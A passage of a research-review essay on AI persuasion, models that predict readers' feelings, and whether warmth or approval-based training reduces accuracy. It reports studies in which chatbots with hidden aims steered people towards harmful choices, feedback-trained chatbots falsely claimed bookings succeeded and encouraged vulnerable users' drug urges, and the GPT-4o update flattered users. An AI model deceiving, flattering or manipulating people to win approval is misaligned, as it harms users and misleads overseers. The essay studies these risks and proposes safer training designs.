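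o3 did this without working out what people thought. When people were playing a role and their views were hidden, o3 asked about those views less than once every two games and revealed more than four facts per game, while human persuaders asked more and revealed fewer than two. Moore and colleagues found that the program, given o3's messages, would have picked o3's proposal only 2% of the time. The human targets made persuasion easier for o3 by volunteering what they wanted and by accepting its choice when they lost nothing by doing so. None of those playing a role chose worse than the program would have, so o3 was not simply exploiting their mistakes.

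This is good evidence that a model can persuade people without modelling them well. But the game also shows that a reader model can help a lot. Seeing the program's views raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. Seeing the views of people with their own values raised it from 43% to 94%, but the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

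Those gains are much larger than the 0.43 points that personal information added in political conversations, possibly because a political persuader loses little by mentioning a fact the listener doesn't care about, whereas in the game mentioning one fact too many lost the argument. If so, understanding the reader matters most to a persuader who has something to hide, such as a salesman whose product is worse than a rival's. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and newer models may be better at discovering people's views without being told them.

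### Evidence that reading people helps

Few experiments have given a persuasive model information about what someone is feeling. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, did so with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

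Participants' opinions moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, which is large for a change participants could not see.

The experiment does not show that the model read anyone's feelings correctly. The researchers removed the measurements and the instructions together, so the instructions may have caused some of the effect. The model asked questions in 68% of its replies with both and 92% without them, and people may find a model more persuasive when it asserts things. Giving the model another person's heart rate would have separated these explanations. With 24 participants, the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

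A larger study found a looser link between persuasion and feelings and personality than its title suggests. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a model about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Many participants said the conversations had changed their opinion somewhat, but their confidence in their original view stayed much the same from week to week.

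People who trusted language models more, or who were more agreeable or outgoing, reported more change. The title also credits emotional appeals, but the emotional tone of the models' replies predicted change less well than trust or personality did. The study had no control group and did not randomize the models' tone, so it cannot show that emotional language persuaded anybody. It does suggest that a manipulator may gain more by using a reader model to find people who are easy to persuade than by using it to choose persuasive words.

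Studies of psychological tailoring have had mixed results:

- *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles did better than generic ones.
- *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found the same for political adverts matched to personality, though the effects on individuals were small.
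- Carrillo and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the other person, had 82% higher odds of changing their opinion than human persuaders did. Some of that advantage may have come from GPT-4 itself and not from the facts.
- In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

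The poor results for mismatched appeals show that a bad reader model can make a persuader less persuasive than having none. Tailoring may add so little on average partly because losses from bad guesses cancel some of the gains from good ones. But there is little evidence so far. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation.

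### Hidden aims

All the persuaders in the political experiments argued openly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with hidden goals. The 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product the person did not need.

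Participants discussed their options with one of three chatbots. A neutral one tried to help them. A manipulative one secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. A third had the same aim and also a list of established psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional decisions, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the purchasing decisions, about 60% shifted with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 36% (according to the abstract) or 28% (according to the results section) with the neutral one. Most participants still described the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

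This is worrying evidence about manipulation, but it does not show that psychological skill was responsible. Adding the list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people chose harmfully; giving the chatbot a hidden aim was enough to influence them. Similarly, Google DeepMind's model changed nearly as many minds on public policy without instructions to manipulate as with them. The chatbot without the list could still flatter people or exploit their worries, so the experiment did not test manipulation without psychology. The list seemed to strengthen people's preference for the harmful products, but it had the opposite effect in the emotional decisions.

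*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot with a hidden persuasive aim in everyday use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

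The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, effects of these sizes would shift about 1% and 21% of voters, respectively.

The campaign was weak partly because it reached few people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who saw its arguments. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation, which left little room for facts.

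Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight away, but days or weeks could pass between a hidden argument and the final survey. The campaign's effect was about 0.10 when there had been an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, though this comparison was not randomised.

The experiment is a reason for caution in applying results from paid conversations to ordinary ones. It does not show how much reader modelling adds to persuasion, because the researchers did not train the chatbot to persuade or to judge when someone would be receptive. A chatbot that could tell when a user was worried about losing her job might bring up basic income at a better moment. It would also have to avoid annoying her, since participants in the campaign were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing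 to keep using it.

### From politics to purchases, fraud and companionship

Answering a question on a political scale has no consequences for the person answering, so results about opinions may not apply to decisions about money or relationships. In the report on the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, and conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to take political action. When a persuader wants someone to act, facts could therefore matter less and understanding people could matter more.

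The contest's own test of behaviour points the other way. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, so facts still worked, but they were chosen for the decision at hand. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers at stirring their emotions, but they rated it higher on every other quality the researchers asked about too, so they may just have found it convincing overall. Donating up to £1 is also a much smaller sacrifice than most purchases.

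Selling a product resembles Moore and colleagues' game more than political debate does. An honest salesman can list facts, but one with a poor product has to work out what the customer already knows and what to keep from her. Sabour and colleagues found that a chatbot can steer people towards bad products, though nobody in their study spent any money.

Modelling readers is probably more useful for fraud than for politics. A fraudster needs his victim to act once, before she checks his story, and a long list of facts gives her more to check. He can also choose his victims, so he gains from predicting who will trust him. Nor does he need the effect to last. In the expert contest, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Such a decline makes AI persuasion less worrying for an election held the following year,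 but it comes too late to protect someone who has already sent a fraudster her savings.

Companionship is even further from the experiments, because almost all the persuaders in them were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Velez and colleagues' participants had used their chatbot for a month, and its hidden campaign moved those who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A company that sells an AI companion may also want something other than a change of opinion, such as another month's subscription. Noticing that someone is lonely is probably more useful for selling a subscription than knowing many facts. In Sabour and colleagues' study, fewer people noticed the chatbots' hidden objectives in emotional decisions than in purchases.

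### Holding the facts constant

To measure what reader modelling adds, researchers would have to rule out the effect of supplying more facts. At each turn, they could have a model write 12 replies that make the same claims at about the same length, and then check every claim. One group of participants would see a reply chosen at random. For a second group, a model trained to predict beliefs would choose the most persuasive reply, and for a third, a model trained to predict both beliefs and feelings would choose it. If both models' choices persuaded people more than random ones, extra facts could not be the reason, and the difference between the two models would show what predicting feelings adds.

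One more group should see replies picked by a general model, as in the proposed trial of forecasts, to show how much the special training adds. To test personal forecasts, the researchers could give the predictors either the participant's own details or a stranger's. If a stranger's details worked equally well, the forecasts would not depend on information about the individual.

Researchers should then repeat the comparison with real purchases. Participants could spend their own money, learn afterwards what the seller had left out, and ask for a refund. A high refund rate would suggest that the wording had misled people instead of helping them find something they wanted. The study would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10% in the share who buy.

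Nobody can ethically run this experiment with real fraud, but many employers already send staff harmless fake scam emails as training. Researchers could vary how a model words those emails and count how many people click. To study companionship, they would need volunteers who talk to a chatbot for months, know that it may try to influence them, and can leave whenever they like. Those conditions would probably make the chatbot less persuasive than a commercial one, so a large effect would be stronger evidence of danger than a small effect would be of safety.

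## Does training on readers' feelings make models less accurate?

Letting models predict readers' feelings but forbidding them to exploit the predictions works only if training can teach the prediction without the exploitation. That isn't possible if learning to predict a patient's fear is enough to make a chatbot tell her comforting falsehoods. But if the falsehoods come only from rewarding replies that please her, developers can teach the prediction and leave out the reward.

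### Training models to sound warm

The best-known evidence that warmth reduces accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models to write in this warmer style: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. People who compared the results found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

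All five warm models made more mistakes. The table gives the average rise in wrong answers on each test.

| Test | Questions about | Rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical cases | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After accounting for differences between models and tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than the average rise on any test and probably describes particular models or conditions. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warmth-trained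 model's reply included an invitation to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and the claim that many people believe he escaped.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user sounded sad, the accuracy gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user admired or deferred to the model. In a separate analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when users added nothing and 12.1 when they expressed an emotion and suggested a wrong answer. A warm model is therefore most likely to give wrong answers to people such as a frightened patient who has misunderstood her diagnosis.

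Several checks suggest that the training did not simply damage the models. Warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most important check was to train three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Telling the original models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects, but it still lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

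The models in this study learned to imitate a warm style, not to predict feelings, and their training didn't use readers' reactions. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm writing often comes with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that imitates the warmth picks up the reluctance too. A model can learn to predict how much a blunt letter will frighten someone without learning to write warm letters, or any letters. The study is a good reason not to make a chatbot warm towards everyone, but it provides little evidence about the effects of training a model to predict feelings.

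### Whether warmth is to blame

Training a model on almost any new text can make it worse at other things. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this explains much of the damage blamed on warmth. They trained three models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies, one from warm rewrites, and one from rewrites whose tone suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support.

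The table averages their published results over the three models, for the tests that measure factual accuracy most directly.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The figures are changes in percentage points from the untrained models. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether or not the replies were made warmer, which is hard to explain if warmth causes the errors.

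If warmth doesn't matter, it is equally hard to explain why the cold models stayed accurate after learning from the same conversations as the warm ones. The studies may conflict because GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, while the neutral replies in the later study were ChatGPT's original answers, saved by users. Imitating an older chatbot's answers could lower accuracy on its own. The later study also used about ten times as many conversations. Neither group tried having GPT-4o write neutral versions of the replies, which would help to separate these explanations.

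Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. After training on warm replies from this set, no model lost more than 2 points on TruthfulQA. But the three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. With replies whose tone suited the subject, one model gained 20 points on the honesty test and the others lost 8 and 6.

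So the warm models retained the facts but were more likely to contradict them, which resembles sycophancy more than forgetting. But the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with 15,870 conversations, all three models scored higher on the same honesty test after training on warm replies than after training on the originals.

Matching tone to the subject also helped without any training. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it got its best score on that test and lost only about a point on mathematics. Following that instruction requires a model to distinguish people who want comfort from people who want an answer, so a little reader modelling may protect accuracy.

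Llama was still sycophantic even after the best of these training methods, resisting the user's opinion on fewer than 10% of the questions in a sycophancy test, up from about 4%.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Training a model to imitate a warm style doesn't use feedback from readers, but rewarding it for their approval does. Such rewards could lead a chatbot to reassure every patient about an operation. Suppose some patients wrongly believe that a herbal tea will cure their infections, and that 40% click "thumbs up" when a chatbot corrects them, compared with 60% when it agrees. Rewarding the chatbot for approval alone would teach it to agree with the false belief.

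Developers normally reward accuracy too, so the result depends on how much weight they give each score:

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

Suppose the accuracy checker misses most errors about herbal tea, so that correcting the patient earns 1.0 for accuracy and agreeing earns 0.9. If w, the weight on accuracy, is 0.7, the correction scores 0.82 and the agreement 0.81, so training favours the correction. If the developers lower w to 0.6, the correction scores 0.76 and the agreement 0.78. This small change in w trains the chatbot to flatter the patient instead of correcting them, although its ability to recognise the truth is the same.

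Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

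OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, even though its written rules discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, so users' approval, which had helped cause the problem, also made it harder to notice.

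OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't prove that the thumbs data was responsible. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### From flattery to manipulation

A chatbot can also win approval by changing what the user knows or does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to write more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down.

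In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users told a chatbot playing a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so that they would reward it for encouraging their urges. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice.

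Nobody had taught this chatbot to predict readers' reactions, but it learned to tell vulnerable people from others because this earned a higher reward. Refusing to train models on readers' feelings would not have prevented this, since a reward for approval can produce the most dangerous kind of reader model. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity stayed about the same after training, because those tests contained few people like its victims.

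The experiment's obvious weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including those who rewarded bad advice. It shows what a model will learn if such people exist, but not how common they are. Similar behaviour appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart to a reply. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The table shows the results of giving the predicted hearts more weight and testing the resulting models on the public.

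| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In the worst cases, it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who had typed nonsense. Its tone also became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

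These results are much milder than those with simulated users. Hearts are also rare, so a 28% rise means about 1.3 per thousand replies instead of 1. The test shows that a reward based on real people's reactions can make a chatbot both more popular and less useful. It doesn't show whether the model made more false claims, because the helpfulness score covers more than accuracy. Accuracy did fall a little when researchers used a reward model to pick the most persuasive political replies.

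It is harder to find out how often this goes wrong in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining people's judgement, and reported that the potential for this appears to be growing. Any increase could come from changes in how people use chatbots as well as from training.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

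Even if users' reactions are sincere, developers may collect them too early. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Participants were asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

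The versions differed in how much they acted like a friend to the user. To make them, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied friendly behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user. They then added or subtracted different amounts of that pattern as the model wrote. The coldest version was formal and distant.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

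Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those with friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average, and their sadness grew faster. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Over the month, about 23% of all participants grew to like their chatbot less but felt sadder about parting from it. The researchers estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a distant one.

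The friendly versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but a month of using them had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. A moderately friendly version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of friendliness.

Developers usually ask people to rate replies from a single conversation. In this trial, such ratings would have made friendliness look almost three times as appealing as it was a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on these ratings may explain why chatbots have become friendlier. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers adjusted the model directly instead of training it on ratings.

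"Attachment" may also be too strong a word for what they measured. Sadness rose most in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, and some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found no proof of true psychological attachment or addiction to chatbots and robots. The finding that the friendly versions became less appealing over time is stronger than the claim that people were becoming dependent on them.

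### Three ways to use readers' reactions

Developers can train a model to predict readers' reactions as its own task, use those predictions in a separate model that checks a chatbot's replies, or reward the chatbot for the reactions it gets.

| Design | What training rewards | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction as its own task | Forecasts that match what readers felt | None of these studies tested it |
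| Separate checking model | Accurate forecasts or warnings about another model's replies | Useful for comparing finished models, unreliable as a filter during training |
| Reactions as reward | Replies that readers like | Less helpful replies with real users, lies with simulated ones |

Suppose an honest letter about a diagnosis causes fear of 70 out of 100, and a falsely cheerful one causes fear of 20. A model that only predicts might receive this penalty:

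penalty = (predicted fear − reported fear)²

A model trained to predict patients' feelings does best by forecasting a distress rating of 70 for the honest letter and 20 for the cheerful one, and it isn't rewarded for keeping patients calm. A chatbot rewarded for calm patients gets more reward by sending the cheerful letter.

Predicting readers' feelings is harder to keep separate from answering questions if one model does both. Training it to predict changes the same weights it uses to answer, and the experiment with neutral replies suggests that even training unrelated to feelings can lower accuracy. The model might also start giving the answer it expects people to believe, which is the human simulator problem. Developers can avoid both problems by training a copy of the model to predict and leaving the original unchanged. The training can then make the original's answers worse only if the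 original is given the copy's predictions.

The checking model therefore needs the most care, because its value depends on how its output is used. Han and colleagues first used their predictor of hearts to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to win hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts those versions went on to receive. But when they used the same predictor as a reward in training, the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The predictor was excellent at comparing ordinary replies, but training pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that scored well without being any better.

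A company that releases whichever version has the highest score is still selecting for hearts. But it does so only a few times a year, and people can examine the chosen version before its release. Training makes many thousands of such selections without anyone reviewing them. Checking for fear or false impressions would also help patients more than checking for hearts, which mostly measure a cheerful tone.

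Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation during training and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it removed the chatbot's lies and left its attempts to talk people out of travelling, so the chatbot learned to make more of those attempts. In the therapy task, the checker removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to do harm from the borderline cases that remained. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced this harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

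Supporters of using reactions as a reward can reply that these experiments rewarded the wrong reactions. *RLVER* (2025) trains empathy with a simulated user whose emotional state, scored from 0 to 100, changes after each reply. The model's reward is the score at the end of the conversation. The simulator calculates the score by fixed rules, which are meant to be harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a simpler reward for chatbots that handle tasks such as bookings. A simulator predicts whether each of several possible replies would leave the user feeling positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the model learns from how each reply compares with the others.

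Comparing replies in this way is fairer when a chatbot has to deliver bad news, because the kindest version can still score well. But if the possible replies include a false one, such as "your room is booked", it will score higher than every honest reply until the traveller arrives at the hotel and finds there is no booking. A reward for feelings therefore needs to be combined with some other way of excluding false replies. Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding empathy directly, together with the length and quality of replies, and concluded that this still weakened factual recall and honesty.

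Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a reply earns credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. This prevents a reply from making up for being unhelpful by attracting hearts, as it can when developers add the scores together. Applied to accuracy, the rule would let a chatbot choose the kindest of several true replies but never a false one. It would work only as well as the accuracy check, and a true reply can still mislead.

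Developers could also wait before asking users for a reaction. A traveller who rates the chatbot after her trip will not reward it for a booking that didn't exist, and over the four-week trial, people's judgments of friendly and distant chatbots became more similar. But waiting doesn't help if developers then reward the wrong thing. A chatbot rewarded for how much people miss it, or how often they come back, might learn to cause the sadness that grew during the trial.

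### Comparing the designs

To find out whether prediction itself harms accuracy, researchers would have to train the same model in several ways on the same material. They could show real readers 50,000 replies to questions with known answers, and ask each reader how they feel, what they now believe and whether they like the reply. They would then make five versions of one model:

- one with no further training
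- one trained on neutral rewrites of the replies, with no information about readers
- one trained to predict what readers reported
- one that is not retrained, but can revise its drafts after a separate predictor comments on them
- one rewarded for readers' approval

The neutral version would show how much any extra training reduces accuracy. If the predicting version made no more errors than the neutral one, learning to predict feelings would not in itself reduce accuracy. If it made more, developers would have to keep prediction in a separate model. The researchers would need about 5,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 15% to 17%. They should also train each version several times, because two runs of the same training can give different results.

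The questions should come from calm users, sad users and users who suggest a wrong answer, since warm models did worst with the last two groups. Some questions should come in pairs that differ only in whether the user seems independent or easily led. If a version of the model makes different claims to those two users, it has begun to use information about people against them. An average score could hide this.

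Finally, readers should report what they believe after reading each version's answers, and rate the answers again a month later. The version that revises its drafts might reassure patients by leaving things out, even if it makes no false claims. If its readers ended up with more accurate beliefs than the readers of the untouched model, predicting feelings would have made the chatbot more honest. If they were only calmer, it would have learned to soothe people, and the developers should show it forecasts of what readers will believe but not of how they will feel.
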